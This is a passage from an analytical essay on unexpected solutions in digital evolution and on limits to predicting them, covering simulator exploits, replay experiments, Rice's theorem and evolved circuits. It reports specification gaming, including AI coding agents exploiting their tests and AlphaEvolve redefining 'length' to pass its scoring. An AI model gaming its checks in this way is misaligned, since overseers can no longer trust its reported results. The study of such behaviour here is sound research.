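### Flaws in the simulator

Even a well-chosen score can reward the wrong behaviour if the simulator calculates it incorrectly. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that slow aircraft to a halt after they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good solution had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on it or its pilot.

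Feldt expected evolution to take many generations to find good solutions, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does when it passes its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded no stress for a landing that would probably have wrecked the aircraft.

Evolution can also exploit a flaw in a finished product. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) evolved neural networks to play Atari games. In each generation, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, played a game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network. In Q\*bert, one network completed the first level in a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms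 blinked and the score kept rising for as long as the network moved around.

According to Lehman and colleagues, exploiting a bug in Q\*bert raised the best score for game-playing programs from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

The same method did not find the bug reliably. Of three networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on the game, one averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best network's scores also varied widely, which suggests it triggered the bug in only about a quarter of its games.

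Researchers can avoid simulator bugs by evolving real hardware, but evolution can then exploit the hardware's surroundings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2002 case in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency in such circuits. The evolved circuit scored almost perfectly but did not generate the oscillation itself. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a high score.

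### Valid solutions nobody expected

Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must use one set of bits to choose which of several other inputs to forward. The system evolved a solution with fewer rules than he thought the task required. His team suspected a bug in the scoring and tried the solution on every possible input, but every answer was correct.

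The solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. For example, if a system stops at the first rule that applies, later rules can leave out conditions that earlier ones have already covered. Hodjat's team had not allowed for this when they judged how many rules the task needed.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known design connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, which makes the robot turn towards a light. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find it. Their robots reached the light, but some backed into it and others approached it by spinning in off-centre circles.

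Only a tiny share of the possible settings produce the well-known design, because it requires a delicate balance between the connections. A very large share produce spinning, so random changes are much more likely to reach it. Spinning also had practical advantages, since it worked at high motor speeds, tolerated differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. Watson and Ficici might have foreseen the result if they had first tried a large sample of random settings, but they would have needed a reason to do so.

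### Convergence with biology

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots from small blocks of four materials. Two contracted in opposition to each other, one was stiff, and one was soft. Some robots developed separate regions of the two contracting materials, which worked like opposing muscles and moved the robot like an inchworm. Others used the stiff material like bone to support long, thin legs, and galloped.

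The researchers had supplied materials that behave like muscle and bone, so evolution only had to arrange them. The robots probably resemble animals because, in both, a limb that bends one way needs something to bend it back.

Lehman and colleagues also place Tierra's parasites in this group, along with the puzzle of why some evolved programs kept getting longer. Researchers could delete much of the added code without changing a program's behaviour. The useless code spread because it protected a program's offspring from harmful mutations. If a program has ten essential instructions, a random change will hit one of them half the time when the program has 20 instructions, but only a tenth of the time when it has 100. Selection therefore favoured longer programs even though the fitness function did not reward length. Biologists had known since the 1940s that natural evolution can favour resistance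 to change.

Whether such a result is surprising depends on who sees it. Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that her simulations had produced nothing interesting. The only clear pattern was that the sizes of both the working and non-working parts of the genome depended on the mutation rate, which she thought trivial. Duret recognised it as a discovery. The simulations had reproduced the known rule that microbes with higher mutation rates have smaller genomes, and no theory had predicted that this would extend to the non-working part.

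### What the anecdotes leave out

The collection shows that experienced researchers have been surprised in many different ways, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but the collection cannot establish this because nobody counted the runs that went as expected. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments, 9 per cent of the experiments produced a surprise worth reporting, but if they came from a million, fewer than one in 10,000 did.

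The accounts also depend on what the experimenters say they expected. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight and give the experimenters some leeway. That is fair, but a more careful colleague might have foreseen some of the results.

In most of the cases, someone soon worked out what had happened, often by watching a video of the behaviour or reading the evolved code. The Q\*bert bug is an exception, since Lehman and colleagues could describe what triggered it but not explain why the game failed to advance. However, a collection like this can include only surprises that someone noticed, and GenProg shows that researchers can miss them for years.

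*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the published repairs from GenProg, whose developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, none of the repairs gave correct outputs even on the inputs used to test them. Some of the tests checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error. GenProg produced a correct repair for only two of the 105 defects.

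Of the 110 repairs that did give correct outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to removing functionality from the program. The empty list was therefore typical of GenProg, and after this count its usual result was easy to predict. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a much simpler system that can only remove functionality. It correctly repaired three defects, one more than GenProg.

### Loopholes that recur

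Dharna and colleagues collected 26 more accounts, mostly from other kinds of machine learning, and found that similar tricks recur. In a later system that used reinforcement learning, creatures again fell over instead of walking. In another experiment, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell. The humanoid immediately dropped to the ground and pushed itself along on its hips, barely using its feet, much like the elbow-walking robot.

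Dharna and colleagues take this recurrence as evidence that unexpected solutions are typical. The recurrence also makes such solutions easier to anticipate, because a designer who has read about Sims's creatures will watch for towers that fall over. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, although new simulations still surprise them.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an AI agent that reviews each AlphaEvolve experiment before it starts, using a list of loopholes the developers already know. The agent caught common loopholes, but others still appeared during the runs. In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote a new list type and changed what "length" meant for it. People can therefore expect a search to exploit its scoring and can often guess how, but they cannot yet list every way in advance.

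### Known tasks and new capabilities

In most of the 32 accounts, the experimenter set the task and was surprised only by how evolution solved it. Watson and Ficici's robots found an unusual way to reach a light but could do nothing else. Tierra's parasites had no set task and were new to that world, but they could not learn or plan. None of the 32 accounts describes an organism that acquired a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

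A surprising solution can hide the lack of the ability its designers wanted. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. But high-performing networks evolved that ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its response each time. When they randomised the order, this strategy stopped working.

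In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to find experiments that produce more complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. The program assembled virtual optics experiments at random and reused the arrangements that worked, although it was not strictly an evolutionary algorithm. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states. He assumed that this limited the entanglement to 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found an arrangement with ten.

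After several days of discussion with his adviser, Krenn found that nothing in the arrangement determined which crystal had produced the photons. This added a possibility he had not counted. The technique dated from the early 1990s, but nobody had connected it with entanglement. The result changed how the physicists understood their experiments, so in Banzhaf's terms it went beyond novelty within a model. However, Krenn had set the task, and the program had gained no new ability.

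### Whether anyone has measured surprise

Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers in digital evolution about how often they are surprised. No such survey appears to have been published, nor does any test of how well experts predict evolutionary runs. Dharna and colleagues again asked only for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, so their collection has no count of ordinary runs either.

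Researchers have measured how often AI coding agents exploit their tests. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which further reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. The rate covers all exploits, whether or not anyone expected them, so it does not measure how often agents surprise their designers.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) calculates surprise as the difference between a solution and the one expected from past behaviour. For example, a player who sees a new card every turn soon expects a new card, so each card is novel but not surprising. However, an algorithm forms these expectations, and people might expect something quite different.

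Researchers in digital evolution could test how well they anticipate results by writing down their predictions before each run and comparing them with a simple rule, such as expecting the score to rise through a loophole. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, made a similar comparison using five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention would have no effect, and often did worse.

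## Whether the outcomes of evolution can be predicted

Mathematicians have proved that nobody, however practiced at forecasting, can predict some things about what a computer program will eventually do. Some researchers have extended these proofs to open-ended evolution. Others have repeated the same evolutionary run many times to see how much the results differ.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

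Some programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve it.

Suppose that someone had written such a program, called Checker. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if Checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if Checker predicts that it will run forever. Checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

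In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its output has a particular property, unless all programs' outputs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will print 7. To find out whether a program P finishes, a programmer could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

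The same argument works for an artificial world that has unlimited memory and can run any program. A designer could place P in the world and program it to release a ready-made learning organism if it finishes. A method that could always tell whether such a world will ever contain a learner would therefore solve the halting problem. If learning does appear, an observer can confirm it by waiting, but if it has not appeared after a billion generations, it may still appear later.

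### Computational irreducibility

Rice's theorem concerns whether something ever happens. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram asked how much work it takes to find out what happens at a particular step. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no faster way to find its result than to run it.

His standard examples are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change together according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1 and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were 0, or if its left neighbour was 0 and the cell itself or its right neighbour, or both, were 1. Both runs below start with a single 1.

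| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

In Rule 90, every row whose number is a power of two has a 1 at each end and 0s everywhere between, so anyone can write down row 1,048,576 without working out the rows before it. The middle column of Rule 30 has no obvious pattern, and a computer running the rule has to work out about half a trillion cells to find the column's value at step one million. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a much faster method exists. At that time, nobody had found one or proved that there is none.

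Some features of Rule 30 are still easy to predict. The pattern grows by one cell at each end in every step, so after a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide. About half of the cells computed so far in the middle column are 1s, which suggests that a guess about a distant cell in that column has about an even chance of being right.

### A theorem about open-ended evolution

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) connect these ideas to evolution in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*. They consider systems with computable rules, no randomness and an unlimited number of possible states. The rules, the starting state and the number of steps are enough to describe any state that such a system reaches. Describing the millionth state therefore takes only about 20 bits more than describing the rules and the starting state, because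 the number one million fits in 20 bits.

The paper defines adaptation by how much a system's state reveals about its environment. A system is adapted at time t if

K(E | Mₜ) ≤ ε,

where Mₜ is its state, E is a description of the environment, and K(E | Mₜ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces E from Mₜ. The limit ε is a matter of choice. An organism that must find food on a grid is adapted, for example, if a short set of rules can turn its genome into the position of the food.

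*Strong* open-ended evolution means that complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls far. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use measures of complexity such as *sophistication*, because the length of the shortest description is highest for random strings and would be a poor measure here. Sophistication splits an object's description into a program, which captures its structure, and leftover random data. It counts only the program, so a string of zeros and a random string both score low.

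If a computable system keeps returning to adapted states while it shows strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list all the times at which it is adapted. Any algorithm can find only a finite number of them. Suppose a program could list them all. That program and the number *i* would then be enough to describe the *i*-th adapted state. The program has a fixed size, and for infinitely many values of *i* the number is random and adds almost no structure. The states' sophistication, which measures their structure, would therefore keep falling back to a low level, and strong open-ended evolution rules this out.

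The theorem does not show that any computable system has strong open-ended evolution. The paper's only example comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and a computer would have to solve the halting problem to run it. The result also depends on how complexity is measured. For example, a program that counts upwards forever is easy to predict, even though the shortest descriptions of its numbers get longer and longer. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for every adequate measure that rates random objects as simple, but they identify one possible exception.

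Nobody can compute when adaptation will occur in such a system, although running it to a particular step still reveals its state at that step.

### Random Boolean networks

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, looked for a similar connection in simulations. Their networks have 100 nodes that are each on or off. Each node reads some of the others and finds its next state in a random table. The team ran 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity for a million steps and scored them with the formula

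Ω = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ,

where T is the number of steps, kⱼ is the length of the *j*-th cycle of states that the network enters, and dⱼ is the time it spends there. An ordinary network settles into one cycle and never leaves. If that cycle has ten states, the network scores 0.00001 after a million steps.

Several altered networks scored higher. Some switched at random between sets of rules, and others had contradictory entries in their tables. López-Díaz and colleagues see this as support for the view that "undecidability-adjacent" mechanisms make sustained novelty possible.

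The evidence for this is weak. An ordinary network of 100 nodes has a finite number of states, so no question about it is undecidable, and the altered networks differ from it by adding chance. The team also reported each mechanism at the settings that gave it the best overall score. Even so, switching between sets of rules scored close to zero in networks with uneven wiring and a random order of updates. The formula also favours long cycles over a variety of cycles, because Ω cannot exceed the longest cycle's length divided by T. The study shows the much narrower result that some kinds of randomness stop a network from settling down.

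### From theorems to real runs

The halting problem rules out a method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to predict. For example, a walker with eight steps will never get past +8. The halting problem also does not rule out a method that is right 99 per cent of the time on the programs people write, or one that sometimes returns "don't know".

Real computers have finite memory, so a program without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, and in principle an observer who waited long enough could always find out which. This doesn't help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Irreducibility is the more serious obstacle for real runs, and it affects finite computers too.

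Someone with a faster computer can get around irreducibility in one sense, by copying an evolving world along with its random numbers and running the copy ahead of the original. However, the organisms still evolve in the copy, so this does not help anyone who wants to know what will evolve before letting it evolve. The method also fails if the original receives input that the copy lacks, such as messages from people.

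Even if the details of a process cannot be predicted without running it, people may still be able to predict the type of outcome, just as they can predict the width of the Rule 30 pattern. Whether they can do this for evolution depends on how much the results vary from run to run, which researchers can measure.

### Gould's thought experiment

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" from a point in the distant past, such as the Cambrian explosion about 540 million years ago. He thought the living world would turn out very different because evolution depends on *contingency*, meaning that small chance events change what can happen later. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he argued that life can evolve along many routes but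 reach only a few outcomes, citing the many cases in which separate species have evolved the same adaptations.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains that natural selection could make outcomes repeatable by leading populations to the few good solutions to a problem. But the outcome may also depend on the order in which mutations happen to appear, or on rare disturbances in the environment.

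*An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024) gives a simple example of how the order of mutations can affect the outcome. Three mutations, A, B and C, are equally useful on their own, and all three together produce a very useful trait. A and B also work well as a pair, but C is harmful when combined with only one of them. If A or B spreads first, the population can reach the full trait through steps that are all beneficial. If C spreads first, the population must either acquire the other two mutations at once or pass through a harmful step. If each mutation is equally likely to spread first, C does so in a third of populations.

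Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment of rerunning evolution, but it is easy on a computer, at least for small worlds. A run with the same random numbers repeats exactly, so researchers change those numbers and keep everything else the same.

### Nineteen runs of Cosmos

*Replaying the Tape* (Taylor and Hallam, 1998) reports 19 runs of Cosmos, a world of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. Every run started with the same 64 programs on a 40-by-40 grid and lasted 300,000 time steps. The researchers recorded twelve measures, including program length, reproduction time and population diversity.

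On measures that showed a trend, each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. But when Taylor and Hallam compared how much a measure changed from one sample to the next, they found almost no differences between runs. They concluded that all the runs behaved in the same general way and that small differences accumulated into different outcomes. Their conclusion is plausible, but they compared only ten samples from each run, so they could easily have missed moderate differences in the rate of change.

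Based on this result, Taylor and Hallam recommended, as a rule of thumb, running every experiment nine times (the original and eight reruns). If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that *n* reruns all resemble it is at most (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at eight reruns. They warned that contingency might play a different role in worlds where organisms interact more. Programs in Cosmos could send each other messages but never evolved to do so, and unlike Tierra's parasites, they could not run each other's code.

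### Separating chance, history and adaptation

Another method divides an evolutionary outcome into three parts. *Adaptation* is the average change across all populations. *Chance* is the variation among populations with the same ancestor, and *history* is the variation among groups with different ancestors. In the made-up example below, two ancestors that evolved separately each start three populations in a new environment.

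| Trait and ancestor | Start | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, ancestor A | 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Fitness, ancestor B | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Genome length, ancestor A | 20 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Genome length, ancestor B | 30 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 30 |

Average fitness rises from 4 to 11, so adaptation contributes 7. Chance makes populations with the same ancestor differ by up to 2. History makes the two groups' averages differ by 2, although their ancestors were 4 apart. Average genome length stays at 25, so adaptation contributes nothing to it, and the groups remain 10 apart in length. A full analysis expresses chance and history as standard deviations and allows for the difference that chance alone would create between the groups.

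A guess of 11 for final fitness would be wrong by no more than 2, whatever the ancestor. Predicting genome length as closely would require knowing the ancestor.

*How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) describes the experiment that the method comes from, which Michael Travisano and colleagues published in 1995. Twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved on glucose for 2,000 generations. The team then took three clones from each population and evolved them on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. This largely erased the differences in fitness that had built up on glucose. Chance and history mattered more for cell size, which was not under direct selection, than for fitness.

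*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) applied the same approach to digital organisms. Adaptation mattered most and history less when the new environment was unlike the old one, but adaptation was slower and history more prominent when the two were similar.

### How deep history can go

Travisano's team had suspected that selection might be unable to erase the effects of a long enough history. Bundy and colleagues tested this in Avida. Ten populations evolved from one ancestor for an average of about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The researchers took the most common organism from each population after 4, 20 and 100 per cent of the run. Each of these 30 organisms then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, 600 in all. One environment rewarded the old 38 functions and 38 new ones,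 and the other rewarded only the new ones. The 600 populations evolved for a fifth as long as the first stage.

In the environment with only new rewards, adaptation influenced fitness more than history did, even after the longest history. In the environment that kept the old rewards, adaptation had several times as much influence as history after the shortest history, but about the same or slightly less after the longest. For all ten original populations, the effect of a longer history on adaptation differed between the two environments in the same direction. If both directions were equally likely, all ten would agree in about one in 500 experiments. Genome length depended mainly on history and chance in both environments.

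An open-ended world probably resembles the environment that kept the old rewards, since new opportunities usually appear alongside existing ones. If so, a good forecast would require knowing the population's past, or at least its current genomes, as well as its current environment.

### Finding the mutation that changed the odds

Replays can also show when an outcome became likely. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 lines of *E. coli*, and after more than 30,000 generations one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present. His group had frozen samples along the way, so Zachary Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different points. Restarts from early samples never evolved the ability again, while some from later samples did. Earlier mutations had therefore made the ability possible long before it appeared.

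Ferguson and Ofria used the same method to study associative learning in Avida, in much finer detail. Learning evolved in 16 of 200 populations. For four of the successful lineages, they restarted evolution about 50 times from every fiftieth ancestor, up to the thousandth. They then did the same for every ancestor in the stretch where the chance of evolving learning rose most. In each lineage, one step raised that chance noticeably more than the others.

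| Lineage | Step | Chance that learning would evolve | Effect on fitness at the time | Step at which learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | Rose to 92% | None | 537 |
| B | 104 | Rose from 44% to 80% | Helpful | 195 |
| C | 279 | Rose by 64 percentage points | Harmful | 305 |
| D | 548 | Rose by 50 percentage points | None | 556 |

The decisive step in lineage A made an important instruction redundant. This changed nothing at first, but it meant that a later mutation could replace the instruction with a useful turn. The lineage's chance of learning had already risen above 50 per cent at step 432, then fallen back to 20 per cent by step 480. Between those steps, mutations had broken some code that stored a cue, which no organism was using yet.

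These steps had no common warning sign. In lineage D, the number of possible pairs of mutations that would produce learning rose from under 800 before the decisive step to over 100,000 after it. In lineage C the number fell, and in lineage B it was zero both before and after.

Ferguson and Ofria chose four lineages that had succeeded, mostly the shortest ones, so these may not be typical. The method also tends to overstate the odds. Escondo and Ferguson's *Summarizing Populations* compared restarts from a single ancestor with restarts from the whole population, using populations of 1,000 bit strings. Restarts from ancestors in the successful lineage gave consistently higher odds. In the original run, a promising mutant could die out before it spread among its competitors, but a restart from that mutant alone skips this stage.

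Even with this bias, a forecaster could have used replays to estimate the odds that a particular lineage would learn, although nobody could have said before the decisive step whether it would. The estimate took thousands of runs, so the forecaster could not have obtained it with much less computation.

### Where separate runs converge

*Convergence* is the arrival of separate lineages or runs at similar solutions. In Avida, it occurs even in the basic mix of instructions that organisms use. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) describes populations that evolved under four mutation regimes, which supplied the 28 available instructions at different rates. The populations still came to use the instructions in similar proportions. The instructions for input, output and *nand* were always common, because organisms need them to earn rewards. Some instructions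 did not spread, including two that often kill an organism when a mutation introduces them.

Evolved results can look similar at one level of description and different at another. Bartsev (2026), in *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process*, evolved many neural networks to recognise a signal, each with six neurons and 36 connection strengths. All of them came to perform the task perfectly, but their connection strengths fell into eight clusters. Two of the neurons are interchangeable, and each of the two can reverse the sign of its connections without affecting the output, which gives 2 × 2² = 8 equivalent arrangements.

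The networks were bound to share a function, because Bartsev stopped each run only when the network could perform the task. The clusters show that someone can know exactly what a network will do without knowing how it will be wired. Some of this variety is trivial, since networks in different clusters can differ only in labels and signs.

Convergence makes prediction easier when the forecaster knows what problem the organisms face. Eyes evolved repeatedly on Earth because light carried useful information in many habitats. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) found that detailed information about how genotypes affect fitness also helped to predict how linked traits would respond to selection. If organisms keep creating new problems for each other, a forecaster would have to predict those problems first.

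### The bias towards simple forms

Random mutation produces some forms more often than others, so some outcomes are more likely even before selection acts. In 2022 Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues argued that this bias favours simple and symmetrical forms because they need fewer instructions.

A hypothetical flower has six petals, each with one of 16 possible lengths, and a genome of 25 bits. If the first bit is 0, the next four bits set one length for all six petals, and the other 20 do nothing. If the first bit is 1, the remaining 24 bits set the length of each petal separately. Only 16 of the 16.8 million possible flowers have equal petals, but half of all random genomes produce one of them. Any particular flower with equal petals is about a million times as likely as any particular flower with unequal petals, because its 20 unused bits can take any values without changing the flower.

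The general form of the argument sets an upper limit on the probability P(x) that a random genome produces the form x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on how the genome codes for the form. If a is 1, each additional bit of description halves the limit. Johnston's team found the expected bias in the shapes of RNA molecules, in clusters of proteins and in a model of a gene network.

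The formula helps in guessing which forms mutation will produce first. But it gives only an upper limit on how likely each form is to arise, so some simple forms may also be rare. Selection can also favour a complex form once one appears. The bias towards simple forms depends on the mutation operator too. A language model that rewrites programs tends to make changes that resemble human code, which may be neither short nor symmetrical.

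### Exact results, odds and unlisted outcomes

Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility support the claim that some exact results are unknowable without running the process. The theorem on strong open-ended evolution supports a similar claim about when adaptation occurs, provided that a system meeting the theorem's conditions exists. None of them rules out estimating the odds of different types of result.

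The replays show that researchers can estimate the odds of outcomes they have thought to look for. Learning evolved in 16 of 200 runs, which implies a chance of about 8 per cent, give or take 4 points. Forecasters who know the environment and the encoding could improve such estimates by taking into account convergence and the bias towards simple forms.

Replays are much less informative about rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs in none of *n* independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 200 runs without it rule out only probabilities above about 1.5 per cent. The estimate also applies only to runs of the same length in the same world. The learning experiment lasted about 3,600 generations, and a run a million times as long might produce outcomes that no short run does.

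In the strongest sense, humans "cannot anticipate" an outcome if it is of a kind that nobody has listed. These experiments do not test whether evolution can produce such outcomes, because the researchers chose what to measure (fitness, genome length or the ability to learn). A long run could test this if researchers first wrote down every kind of outcome that people expected.

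## Whether people can understand what evolution builds

Rerunning evolution can show how often learning appears, but not how any particular learner works. Researchers can study that after the run by examining the finished program, network or circuit. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can explain how a system produces its behaviour. A system can be easy to predict and still hard to explain. For example, everyone knows that a working sorting program will put the numbers it is given in order, but the computer scientist Daniel Hillis evolved some sorting programs that he could not explain.

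### Hillis's sorting programs

A *sorting network* is a fixed list of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons are enough to sort any four numbers.

| Positions compared | List afterwards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 2 3 1 | |
| 1 and 2 | 2 4 3 1 | Puts the first pair in order |
| 3 and 4 | 2 4 1 3 | Puts the second pair in order |
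| 1 and 3 | 1 4 2 3 | Finds the smallest number |
| 2 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 | Finds the largest number |
| 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 | Puts the remaining two in order |

The last column explains the purpose of each comparison. A reader who follows it can see that the network will sort any four numbers, not just these.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, looked for networks that sort 16 numbers with few comparisons. Between 1962 and 1969, researchers had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 to 60. Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks and scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The best had 65 comparisons. He then let the test lists evolve too, as "parasites" that were rewarded when networks failed to sort them. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, so the population did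 not get stuck, and the best network had 61 comparisons.

People can prove that such a network works without understanding how it works. A network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will correctly sort every list of numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a network for 16 numbers always sorts correctly.

In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled evolving sorting programs that were much more efficient than any he could write. He could see every line of their code but "couldn't explain how they worked". He thought there might be no explanation, at least in the sense of a story about causes and effects. He compared the programs to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know all of its few hundred nerve cells and how they connect but, in his view, still cannot explain how its nervous system works.

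This is one person's recollection, and someone else might have found an explanation that Hillis missed. Hillis also started the 1990 populations with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best human-made networks, so people could have supplied about half of a 61-comparison network.

Still, there is a reason to expect very short programs to be hard to explain. Each comparison in the four-number network has one purpose, but a search that keeps shortening a program favours instructions that serve several purposes, and then no instruction has a simple description. Similarly, in Avida, 22 of the 35 instructions that one organism needed for EQU also served simpler functions.

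### Thompson's circuit

Hillis could at least see every part of his programs. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the engineer Adrian Thompson describes a 1996 circuit whose behaviour depends on more than its diagram shows. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

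Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can reconnect. The circuit could use 100 of these cells, and 1,800 bits described their settings. It had no clock or other component for measuring time. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task impossible under these conditions.

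In each generation, the computer loaded 50 circuits onto the real chip, one after another, and played each ten half-second bursts of sound. A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

He then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to find out which cells mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them. Fixing one such cell disrupted the circuit severely, although no other cell used its output. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

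Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it was exposed to during evolution. Outside this range, it still separated high tones from low ones, but the boundary between them moved. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Retellings sometimes make the circuit sound more fragile than this. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

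A human design would also vary from chip to chip if it had no clock. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded a hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model and measured frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 million cycles per second. Ordinary digital circuits keep such differences from affecting their output by making each part wait for a clock signal. Thompson deliberately left out the clock, so his circuit's dependence on one chip has more to do with unconstrained hardware than with evolution. Few people could repeat Thompson's experiment, because the manufacturer discontinued the chip and chip makers stopped publishing the format of their chips' settings.

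### What later analysis found

Thompson and a colleague later studied the circuit in more detail, using methods closer to neuroscience than to engineering. They probed its internal signals, measured its power consumption, simulated it, and rebuilt it from separate components.

Researchers found that the evolved circuit measures the length of each pulse in the tone and settles on its answer within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends. They could not detect any activity during the pulse, yet the circuit somehow ends a long pulse in a different state from a short one. Its logic comes to rest within a few tens of billionths of a second, while a pulse of the lower tone lasts 500 millionths of a second.

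Studying an ancestor of the final circuit helped the researchers explain part of this. The ancestor, the first circuit in the run to respond to the tones, oscillated after each pulse at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Similar oscillations occur inside the final circuit, and the researchers worked out how its other parts turn them into a steady output. They also found that the apparently unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, so holding these cells fixed probably alters the signals' delays.

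They never found out how the chip retains the length of the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version reproduced the effect. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip.

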